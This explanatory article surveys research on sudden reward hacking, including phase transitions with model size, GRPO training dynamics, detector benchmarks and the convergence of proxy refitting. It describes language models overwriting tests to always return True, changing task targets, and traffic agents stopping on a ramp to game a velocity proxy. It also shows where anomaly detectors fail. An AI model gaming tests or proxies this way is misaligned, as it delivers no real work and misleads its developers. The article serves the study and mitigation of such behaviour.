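# Sudden Onset of Reward Hacking and the Convergence of Retraining

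## Proxy rewards, optimization power and refitting

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score through behavior that its designers did not want. It arises because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the system on a *proxy reward*, an imperfect score that a computer can calculate, instead of the *true reward*, the score that would express their purpose. The system can then raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. A behavior that does this, such as a trick that fools one test, is an *exploit*.

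The change from good behavior to hacking can be abrupt. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true and proxy rewards first rose together, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Designers who discover an exploit usually correct the proxy and retrain. Researchers have found conditions under which this repeated correction converges, but those conditions largely rule out abrupt changes in behavior.

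### A hospital target and a program that passes its tests

People hack measures too. In 2009 the New Zealand government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 percent of patients from the emergency department within six hours. The goal was prompt care in uncrowded departments, and the proxy was the length of stay recorded by hospital staff, which no independent body checked. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined four hospitals and found "clock-stopping" at all of them, meaning that staff recorded patients as gone who were still there. Hospitals also moved patients who were close to the limit into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted toward the target. By 2012 recorded stays clustered just under the limit. The share of admitted patients with a recorded stay of 346 to 360 minutes was about 4 percentage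 points above the average of the neighboring quarter-hours at three hospitals, and more than 8 points above it at the fourth.

The order of events is the interesting part. Patients gained real benefits in the first 18 months, and gaming intensified only afterwards. At two of the hospitals it rose more steeply once new short-stay facilities opened in 2011. The target had not changed by then, but the staff had more ways of meeting it. (Means were not everything. One hospital gamed heavily with hardly any spare beds, under strong pressure from its management.)

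*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the programming version, in which language models play an arithmetic game. The model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 36, (5 + 7) × 3 is a solution. The model is given two files that it can edit: one holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the other holds a test that checks the answer.

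The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses the original numbers correctly. A hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The model can replace the test with a line that always returns "True", or it can change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7. Khalifa and colleagues saw both. One model, first trained on examples that included a little cheating, almost always overwrote the test when it hacked. A smaller model without that preparation changed the target instead. The researchers kept the true reward out of training and computed it only to measure the gap between the two rewards. Outside such testbeds, a true reward that is exact and easy to compute seldom exists, so designers use a proxy.

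### How training reinforces whatever scores well

These models learned to hack through *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions or a language model chooses its outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. At each training step, the computer samples a batch of rollouts from the current policy, scores them with the proxy reward, and adjusts the network to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Training never uses the true reward. It cannot directly reward an exploit until a rollout contains it, but once an exploit has appeared and scored well, the next batch is more likely to contain it.

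A raw score is a poor guide to how strongly to adjust. A reward of 1 is unremarkable on a problem that every rollout solves, and informative on a problem that almost every rollout fails. Older methods therefore trained a second network to predict the score to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network and introduced *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. In the basic version, a rollout with reward r has the *advantage*

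A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The method also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update and penalizes it for drifting far from a reference copy.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used groups of 16 rollouts. Suppose that one rollout passes the tests and earns 1 while the other fifteen earn 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the lone success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the sixteen pass, each success has an advantage of only 1. If all pass, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Comparison within the group therefore gives a rare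 success a lot of weight, whether it is a correct program or an overwritten test.

### Optimization power

Whether a proxy can go wrong depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues made this exact. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

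J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change in behavior raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and its true reward falls from 2 to 1.

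Now suppose that the robot's battery lasts for one room at most. The conflict disappears, because no available policy beats cleaning the attic on either score. With a better battery, the same proxy becomes hackable. The extreme case is the set of all policies, including those that choose randomly among actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that every pair of rewards is hackable on this set unless the two rank all policies the same way or one of them ranks all policies equally. This result concerns what could happen, and leaves open whether training will ever lead to the harmful change in policy, and how quickly.

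In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined *optimization power* as the effective range of policies that an agent can search. It grows with the size of the model, the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In experiments with four simulated environments, they found several capability thresholds at which behavior changed in kind and the true reward fell sharply. They called these *phase transitions*, a term from physics that here only describes the shape of a curve.

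### Three axes for a sudden change

Since optimization power has several sources, a graph of hacking can have several different horizontal axes, and "sudden" means something different on each.

Some studies compare separate models of increasing capability. For example, a model can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) only by cheating, because the coding tasks have no honest solution, and stronger models generally cheated more often. Since such studies compare models by capability rather than training time, a jump would mean that one model behaves quite differently from a slightly weaker one, although each may have changed only slowly during its own training.

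Other studies track one model across the steps of a single training run. They usually measure the *hack rate*, the share of rollouts that contain an exploit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which the hack rate reaches one half. Other researchers use different thresholds, so a reported onset is hard to interpret without its threshold.

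Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show how much a model's behavior can change during training while its size stays fixed. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. For roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but added checks that their own programs failed. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly, which seldom worked at that difficulty. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that pass whatever the program does, and this soon became their dominant behavior. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, while the other model still did. The number of training steps alone therefore did not cause the return to rewriting tests.

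The remaining axis is how fine-grained the agent's actions or observations are. Pan and colleagues varied it by rounding the acceleration of simulated cars to coarser or finer values, and by changing how much of a simulated population received random infection tests. The network can stay the same size while only its actions or observations become more precise.

A sudden jump in hacking during training does not imply a sudden jump across model sizes, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, four models of increasing size start hacking at steps 260, 220, 180 and 140, and in each run hacking takes over within ten steps. Every run contains a jump, but the onset comes a steady 40 steps earlier with each larger model. If all runs stop at step 200, the final hack rate jumps from near zero to near 100% between the second model and the third. If they stop at step 300, all four models hack and there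 is no jump across sizes. Conversely, a large model may hack while a small one does not, even though the large model's hack rate rose gradually over thousands of steps.

Even the timing of a jump within a run depends on more than the model. When Deng and colleagues started training from the same policy but changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the onset moved substantially.

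### Refitting the proxy

Designers usually respond to a hacked proxy by *refitting* it, which means fitting it again on the behavior that optimization against it produced. Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed an early need for this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, where they trained game-playing agents on a reward predictor fitted to human judgments. When they fitted the predictor in advance and did not update it, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. As the policy changed, the agent reached situations that the predictor's data did not represent. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

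The standard way to train language models on a proxy reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which output they prefer, and the policy then trains on the reward model's score. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this practice as widespread in industry but its effect as uncertain. They say it might end the exploitation of the reward model, only postpone it, or lead from one form of it to the next in a recurring cycle. Shao and colleagues built a similar loop into a version of GRPO, in which the reward model keeps training on the current policy's outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data.

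When the proxy is a set of tests rather than a learned model, refitting is repair work. Deng and colleagues describe researchers repeatedly finding hacks in the rollouts, intervening to prevent them, and watching for new ones. Each round takes resources. Guo and colleagues used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. Hospital targets need similar upkeep. Tenbensel and colleagues advise officials to adapt a target that shows signs of wearing out after two or three years.

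This process may never settle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2021) studies a general form of it, in which a deployed model changes the data used to fit its successor. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper describes the common view of retraining as a "cat and mouse game" and looks instead for a *stable point*, a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Its proof that retraining converges to such a point assumes, among other things, that a small change in the model does not have an outsized effect on the resulting data.

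For a proxy reward, the convergence proofs assume that each small revision of the proxy changes the optimized behavior only a little. Sudden reward hacking casts doubt on this assumption but does not refute it outright. Most of the experiments keep the proxy fixed and strengthen the optimizer, with a larger model, more steps or finer actions, while the proofs keep the optimizer fixed and change the proxy. If behavior can jump when the optimizer gets stronger, does it also jump when the proxy changes slightly, and what then remains of the guarantee that refitting converges?

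## Experiments that found thresholds in model size

The claim that reward hacking can begin at a threshold of capability comes largely from Pan and colleagues. They trained agents with neural networks of many sizes on nine flawed proxies and compared the true reward each agent earned. With five of the proxies, larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones. In four of those cases, the researchers judged the drop steep enough to call it a phase transition.

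### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, an agent controls a few autonomous cars among a larger number of cars that follow a standard model of human driving. The agent observes the position and speed of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration of each car it controls. The road layouts include a highway with an on-ramp and a bottleneck where the lanes narrow.

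In the COVID simulator, the agent sets social distancing rules, which have five levels of severity, for a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Every day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or keeps the rules. In the glucose simulator, the agent doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, using the last four hours of readings and doses. The fourth environment is the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies over a river and scores points by destroying enemies.

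The proxies have three types of flaw. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right things but weights them incorrectly, like a traffic score that penalizes hard acceleration too little. A proxy with an *ontological* flaw uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average velocity in place of commute time. A proxy with a *scope* flaw covers too small an area or too short a period. If a city monitors only its highways, congestion can move to the side streets without lowering the score.

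| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Type | True reward fell with size | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
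| COVID | Gives health costs too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes rough movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |

Three of the four transitions come from the traffic simulator and the fourth from the COVID simulator. The three traffic cases share the same simulated drivers and the same kind of agent, so the four transitions are not independent observations.

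Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents by jointly changing the width and depth of the policy network and of a second network that helps training by predicting future reward. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. The researchers kept the proxy the same within each comparison.

*Riverraid* shows that a strong optimizer and a flawed proxy need not add up to a bad result. In one version, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger agents steered better and shot less. They also survived longer and flew past more checkpoints, which earn points, so the true reward rose as well. (A few agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could neither crash nor need to shoot.)

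### What the larger agents did differently

The best-known case is the highway on-ramp, where the true reward favors a short average commute and the proxy favors a high average velocity. Smaller agents merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, so the people in those cars never finished their commute. Stopping raised the average velocity because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp and no longer had to slow down.

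To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to merge, and each has 2.7 kilometers to go. If the car merges, it travels at 20 meters per second and slows the highway cars from 30 meters per second to 27. If it blocks the ramp, the highway cars keep going at 30. The simulation ends after 600 seconds and counts those 600 seconds as the blocked car's commute time.

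| | Car merges | Car blocks the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the 20 highway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Velocity of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Mean velocity (proxy)** | **26.7 m/s** | **28.6 m/s** |
| Commute of each highway car | 100 s | 90 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 135 s | 600 s |
| **Mean commute (lower is better)** | **101.7 s** | **114.3 s** |

Blocking the ramp raises the mean velocity by 1.9 meters per second, which the proxy rewards, but adds almost 13 seconds to the mean commute. The two measures diverge because a stopped car's velocity stays at zero however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. In this example, blocking makes the mean commute worse once the ramp car has waited more than 335 seconds, and a longer simulation would lengthen the mean commute further while the proxy stayed at 28.6.

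With these numbers, the proxy favors merging over blocking if merging slows the twenty highway cars by less than 1 meter per second each, because the ramp car's own 20 meters per second then outweigh their combined loss. An agent that merged very smoothly could therefore score well on both measures. The larger agents in the experiment became better at raising the average velocity, but they did so by stopping.

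In the COVID case, the proxy combined public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones, before many people were in intensive care. By acting early, they kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, which scored well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues argue that the political cost of this policy would be high, because the public would face severe restrictions with few visible signs of an epidemic.

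This is a weaker example of hacking than the blocked ramp. Many epidemiologists would defend early restrictions, and whether the larger agents behaved badly depends on how much weight political cost deserves. It is also less clearly a qualitative change, because a government can tighten its rules earlier by any number of days, while a car either merges or does not.

The glucose case also depends on a value judgment. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient who could not easily afford it. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger agents' treatment cost more overall. The true reward fell with size, but the researchers marked no transition.

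### More training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues point out that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent, so they tested three other sources of optimization power, each in a single environment.

To test the effect of training time, they used *Riverraid* with a true reward for staying alive while moving smoothly, and a proxy that penalized rough movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The true reward did not fall with network size under what appears to be the same proxy. If it is the same, then even when a proxy looks safe across model sizes, the true reward can still fall over a long training run. The abstract of the study's 2021 workshop version listed model size, action resolution and observation noise, but not training time, which was added later.

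The researchers varied the precision of actions by rounding a traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and kept the network size fixed. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. They varied the quality of observations by increasing the share of a simulated population that received random COVID tests. As the agent's information improved, the true reward tended to fall slightly, again without a clear change in the proxy reward.

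All three checks support the view that more optimization power can lower the true reward. They do not show that it does so abruptly, because the marked transitions are all in model size. The last two are somewhat odd as examples of hacking, because an agent that hacks a proxy normally gains proxy reward as it loses true reward, and here the proxy reward hardly changed. Finer actions or better information may have created new ways to earn the same proxy reward, and the agents may have ended up using ones that happened to be worse for people.

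### A positive correlation did not prevent hacking

These proxies usually correlated positively with the true reward, and the correlation was often high, so a sensible designer might not have noticed a problem. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 rollouts of the same agent, both for an early version from the first 1 percent of training and for the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training than early in it, but the only proxy with a negative correlation was velocity at the on-ramp.

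Even that proxy looks reasonable under other conditions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied the same merge and found that when the autonomous cars drove roughly as people do, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, as a designer would expect. The relationship no longer held when they trained an agent to maximize speed. People hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving data contain almost no evidence of how well the proxy works when a car does.

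They turned this observation into a theorem. Start with a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving such as human-like driving, and let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the situations that it encounters. Now optimize the proxy to get a new policy. Let G_proxy and G_true be its gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) × (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

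where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions is from that of the base policy. The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the theorem guarantees a true gain only when √(1 − 0.64) × √χ², or 0.6 × √χ², is less than 1. This requires χ² to be below about 2.8. An agent that waits on the ramp forever spends much of its time in a situation that human drivers almost never create, so its χ² is far above 2.8 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the correlation has not changed.

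Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe the extreme case, in which the base policy never reaches some situation and the correlation therefore places no limit on how bad the true reward can be there. Their method trains an agent against the worst true reward consistent with the measured correlation, instead of trusting the proxy as it stands.

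A correlation calculated on current behavior therefore gives designers poor warning of a coming transition. It can stay high until the agent finds the exploit, because the data contain few examples of the exploit before then.

### Detecting hacking by distance from a trusted policy

Past performance gives little warning of a sudden fall in the true reward, which may be hard to observe at all in a real city or hospital. Pan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called Polynomaly, which treats the problem as anomaly detection. A detector receives one *trusted policy*, whose behavior people have checked and found acceptable, and must identify which of a set of other policies are hacking.

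The benchmark has five tasks, four from the traffic simulator and one from the COVID simulator. Its policies come from networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy is always a small or medium-sized network, since these had earned reasonable true rewards.

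The detectors measure how far an unknown policy is from a trusted one and treat a distant policy as suspicious. They run the policies and compare the probabilities that each assigns to every action. Two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, measure the difference at each step. The detector then takes either the average over all steps or the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest.

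Pan and colleagues scored the detectors with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hacking policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50 percent. The detectors scored between 45 and 89 percent, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

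No detector was best on every task. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 89 percent on the traffic bottleneck but 45 percent on the COVID task, slightly worse than guessing. The range of the Hellinger distance scored 88 percent on the COVID task but only 57 percent on the merge with the scope flaw. On the blocked ramp, the two detectors based on averages scored in the low to middle fifties, and the one based on the range scored 71 percent. A policy that departs from normal behavior only at a few decisive moments may look ordinary on average but unusual in its range, although the experiments did not test this explanation.

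These scores are imprecise. The COVID task has only 13 policies, so ranking one of them differently can move the result by more than ten percentage points. The design may also inflate the scores, because it removes the ambiguous cases. The trusted policy and many of the acceptable ones are fairly small, so a detector could also score well by flagging policies from large networks, whether or not they hack.

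The more basic difficulty is that small differences in action can add up. In an example Laidlaw and colleagues give from the glucose simulator, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and over time the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Although the two policies take similar actions, they differ greatly in their *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters as it runs.

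They also proved that an environment with this problem exists for every penalty in a broad family based on differences between action probabilities. Their construction includes a good state and a bad state, with no way back from bad to good. Of the two, each policy almost always begins in the good state, and at every step it has some chance of leaving. Suppose the base policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving per step and a second policy has a 2 percent chance. Their actions are almost identical, but with later steps discounted as usual, the base policy spends half of its time in the good state and the second policy only a third. If the proxy rewards the bad state, the second policy can gain more proxy reward than it loses through the penalty on unusual actions.

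The theorem concerns penalties during training and Polynomaly's detectors evaluate finished policies, but both rely on the same kind of distance. A detector that compared occupancy measures might do better. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on occupancy measures worked better than penalties on action probabilities in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators. In the COVID and glucose simulators, no penalty on action probabilities clearly improved the true reward over the base policy.

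Distance has another limitation as a warning sign, because a policy can also be unusual when it is better. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in simple grid-based environments, a penalty on distance from a safe policy often could not suppress hacking without also suppressing real improvement. The study's method instead predicts what the old and new policies would do and scores both predictions with an evaluator that stays fixed during the comparison. In a box-moving task, it avoided hacking even when its predictions came from a rough model learned from 50 episodes of random moves. The method requires an evaluator that already ranks hacking below honest behavior.

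### How firm the thresholds are

The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker than the evidence for a decline. Pan and colleagues do not say how many agents they trained at each size. They marked phase transitions on the graphs where the true reward dropped suddenly, but they give no numerical test for one. The benchmark gives some idea of the experiment's scale, since it has about two dozen labeled policies for velocity at the on-ramp and fewer for each of the other tasks.

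With so few points spread over such a wide range of sizes, it is hard to tell a jump from a steep slope. If ten networks rise in size by equal factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000 parameters, each has a little more than twice as many parameters as the one before. A collapse in true reward between the fifth and the sixth would look the same on the graph whether it happened at one particular size or was spread evenly between the two. The choice of measure can also make a smooth change look abrupt, an objection that has been central to the debate about language models.

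The change in behavior is better evidence of a threshold than the shape of the curve, because merging and stopping are different strategies regardless of the scale on which the results are plotted. Pan and colleagues write that behavior typically shifted at the marked transitions. However, their detailed descriptions compare only a smaller agent with a larger one. An agent of intermediate size might merge in some rollouts and stop in others, in which case the average true reward would decline gradually.

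Later researchers have used these simulators mostly to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, repeating each training run five times with different random seeds. Without a penalty, the agents hacked in all three. In the traffic simulator, their median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −930 for agents trained directly on the true reward. This gap was far larger than the differences between runs.

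That confirms that the proxies are hackable, but it is little evidence about thresholds, because Laidlaw and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, used one network size per simulator. Laidlaw's group also adjusted the training settings, partly to ensure that hacking would occur without a penalty, so they could test whether a penalty prevented it. In the glucose simulator, they swapped the two rewards, making patient health the true reward and a measure that favored cheaper treatment the proxy, so their glucose work is more a new experiment than a repetition.

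Their results do contain a different sort of jump, which appeared when they varied the strength of the penalty for straying from the base policy, with the network and training time fixed. In the traffic simulator, with one type of penalty on occupancy measures, raising the strength to 25 times the lowest setting made almost no difference, and the median true reward stayed between about −61,000 and −57,000. At 50 times the lowest setting it was still −53,400, but at 100 times it was −1,250, better than the base policy.

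In the glucose simulator, by contrast, the median true reward improved step by step, from about −577,000 through −498,000, −364,000, −182,000 and −101,000 to −62,000, as the same type of penalty grew 40-fold. This may be because an insulin dose can change by any amount, whereas there may be few useful compromises between a blocked ramp and a completed merge. That explanation would also fit the earlier experiment, in which Pan and colleagues marked transitions in traffic but not in glucose, although the comparison is loose because the rewards were swapped.

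The traffic runs also show why a single run per setting can mislead. With another formula for the penalty, the median at one intermediate strength was −1,350, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was about 30,000, so some runs must have hacked while most did not. The runs largely agreed at half that strength, where the median was −54,400, and at twice that strength, where it was −1,150. Near the boundary, the strategy an agent ended up with depended on chance. If the same happens near a threshold in model size, training one agent per size would produce what looks like a clean jump, possibly at the wrong size.

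These penalty experiments come closer to refitting than the size experiments do, because they change what the agent optimizes. Doubling the penalty is a sizable revision, though, and the results do not show how narrow the boundary is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the benchmark environments of Pan and colleagues to study repairs to the proxy itself. It argues that correcting the reward for only a few transitions (single moves from one state to the next) may be enough to turn a very poor policy into an optimal one. In that case, a revision that leaves most of the proxy unchanged can replace the agent's entire strategy.

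## How a gradual gain in capability can switch the whole policy

A smooth gain in capability can cause a sharp fall in true reward in two ways. In a *crossing*, the agent could always have used either an honest policy or an exploit, and the exploit's proxy score grows faster until it overtakes the honest policy's. In a *discovery*, the agent could not carry out the exploit until it became capable enough.

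### A crossing between two policies

Let c stand for capability. Suppose that an honest policy earns 10 + c on both the proxy and the true reward, because a more capable agent does the job better. An exploit earns 6 + 2c on the proxy but always 2 on the true reward. An agent that picks whichever policy has the higher proxy score then gets these results:

| Capability c | Honest policy's proxy score | Exploit's proxy score | Best proxy score | True reward of the chosen policy |
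|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 3.9 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 4.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

The two proxy scores meet at c = 4, where both are 14. Below that point the best proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of capability, and above it by 2. At c = 4 the true reward drops from 14 to 2, but a designer who watches only the proxy sees a continuous score that starts to improve faster.

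The agent gains no new ability at c = 4. It could have used the exploit at c = 1, but would have earned 8 instead of 11. The switch happens because extra capability raises the reward from the exploit more than the reward from honest work. Extra capability can also favor honest work, as in the invented on-ramp example, where enough skill at merging would have ended the exploit.

### Why the best score is continuous and the best policy is not

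The example follows from a general fact about maximization. Suppose that a small gain in capability changes the proxy score of every available policy by at most δ. The new best score is at most δ below the old one, because the policy that was best before loses at most δ. It is also at most δ above, because no policy scored higher than the old best and none gains more than δ. The maximum therefore changes continuously, even if a different policy becomes best. The true reward depends on which policy is best, so it can jump when the best policy changes.

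If two policies' proxy scores change continuously and the lower score ends up higher, the scores must be equal at some point in between, even though exact ties are rare among scores picked at random. At that point, the agent can switch between policies that have the same proxy score but very different true rewards.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proved a version of this for a changing reward and a fixed optimizer, as in refitting. If no single reward changes by more than δ, the best achievable total changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10δ. There is no such limit on how much the best policy can change. Wherever a finite number of actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. In the table's example, an agent with c = 3.9 is honest by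 a margin of 0.1, so a revision of the proxy that adds 0.2 points to the exploit's score makes the agent switch to the exploit, and the true reward falls from 13.9 to 2.

The best policy is stable when no other policy scores close to it. At c = 1 the honest policy leads by 3 points, so no revision that changes each score by less than 1.5 can alter the agent's choice. The effect of a small correction to a proxy therefore depends on the gap between the best policy's score and the next best, and designers seldom know that gap.

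A crossing also need not produce a jump if the agent can compromise. Suppose that it can use the exploit for a share q of its work, and that spot checks cost it q² points. Its proxy score is

(1 − q)(10 + c) + q(6 + 2c) − q²,

which is highest at q = (c − 4)/2 for c between 4 and 6. The agent now moves from no exploitation at c = 4 to complete exploitation at c = 6, and its average true reward falls gradually from 14 to 2. Without the spot checks, every compromise scores between the two pure policies, so the agent has no reason to stop halfway.

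Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture a threshold of this kind for agents that can make their own work harder to evaluate. Their model agent divides limited resources between the task and degrading the evaluation. When resources are scarce, a unit used on the task is worth more than one used on degrading the evaluation. As resources grow, returns on the task diminish until the reverse is true. This remains a conjecture because they have not shown in general that the switch happens only once. Even if it does, the agent might divert only a little at first, so the true reward could decline gradually from the threshold.

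Randomness smooths a crossing too. Many training methods add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Xu proved that with such a bonus, a small change in the reward causes only a proportionally small change in the optimal policy. If the agent in the example makes a single choice between the two policies and the bonus has strength α, it picks the exploit with probability

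1 / (1 + e^(−(c − 4)/α)).

With α = 1, this probability rises from 10 to 90 percent between c = 1.8 and c = 6.2. With α = 0.1, it does so between 3.78 and 4.22. Both curves are continuous, but an experiment comparing agents at c = 3 and c = 5 would show a jump in the second. The drawback of a strong bonus is that the agent often chooses worse options even when the proxy is sound.

### Discovering an exploit

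The continuity argument compares the same policies before and after the gain in capability. It fails when the model discovers a new policy, because that policy can have a much higher proxy score than any old one.

Action resolution gives a simple example. Suppose a car's acceleration is rounded, as in the experiment of Pan and colleagues, and an exploit needs an acceleration from 0.10 to 0.15. With steps of 0.2, the agent can choose 0 or 0.2 but nothing in between, so it cannot carry out the exploit (assuming that alternating between the two does not work just as well). With steps of 0.05, it can choose 0.10 or 0.15. If the honest policy earns 10 on both rewards, and the exploit earns 16 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, the smaller steps raise the best proxy score from 10 to 16 and lower the true reward from 10 to 2, even though each individual policy's score stays the same.

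Making the step smaller can remove options. A step of 0.10 permits this exploit, but a step of 0.09 rules it out again, because its multiples jump from 0.09 to 0.18. Every step of 0.05 or less permits it. A finer grid keeps all the old actions only when the old step is a whole multiple of the new one, so hacking could appear, disappear and reappear in an experiment that shrinks the step by arbitrary amounts.

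In another case of discovery, a better battery made a safe proxy hackable for the household robot of Skalse and colleagues. They also proved that safe proxies exist for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected form of the theorem. For any true reward and any finite set of policies, apart from a degenerate case, there is an unhackable proxy that still distinguishes between policies and ranks them differently from the true reward. The proxy's safety applies only to that set, and an agent that gains a new action has a larger set of policies.

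Discovery is less clear-cut for language models. They typically give every possible text some probability, so they could in principle produce any exploit, though it may be too rare to appear in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports that reasoning about exploits emerged before sustained hacking, which may be a sign of discovery in progress.

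Refitting the proxy changes how policies score but does not give the agent finer actions or a larger network. If the optimizer is fixed and always finds the best policy, refitting can therefore make a different policy score highest (a crossing), but it cannot make new policies available to the agent (a discovery).

### Telling a crossing from a discovery

The proxy reward can help distinguish a crossing from a discovery. If the agent always finds the best available policy, a crossing changes only the slope of the proxy curve, while a discovery can make the curve jump. Under that assumption, a jump would be evidence of discovery. A smooth curve is weaker evidence of a crossing, because a newly available exploit may score only slightly better than honest behavior.

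Real training often stops short of the best policy, which complicates the test. Suppose the agent in the first example keeps its honest policy until the exploit would score 3 points more. It then switches at c = 7, the proxy score jumps from 17 to 20, and the true reward falls from 17 to 2. The graph looks as if the agent had just discovered the exploit, although the exploit was available from the start.

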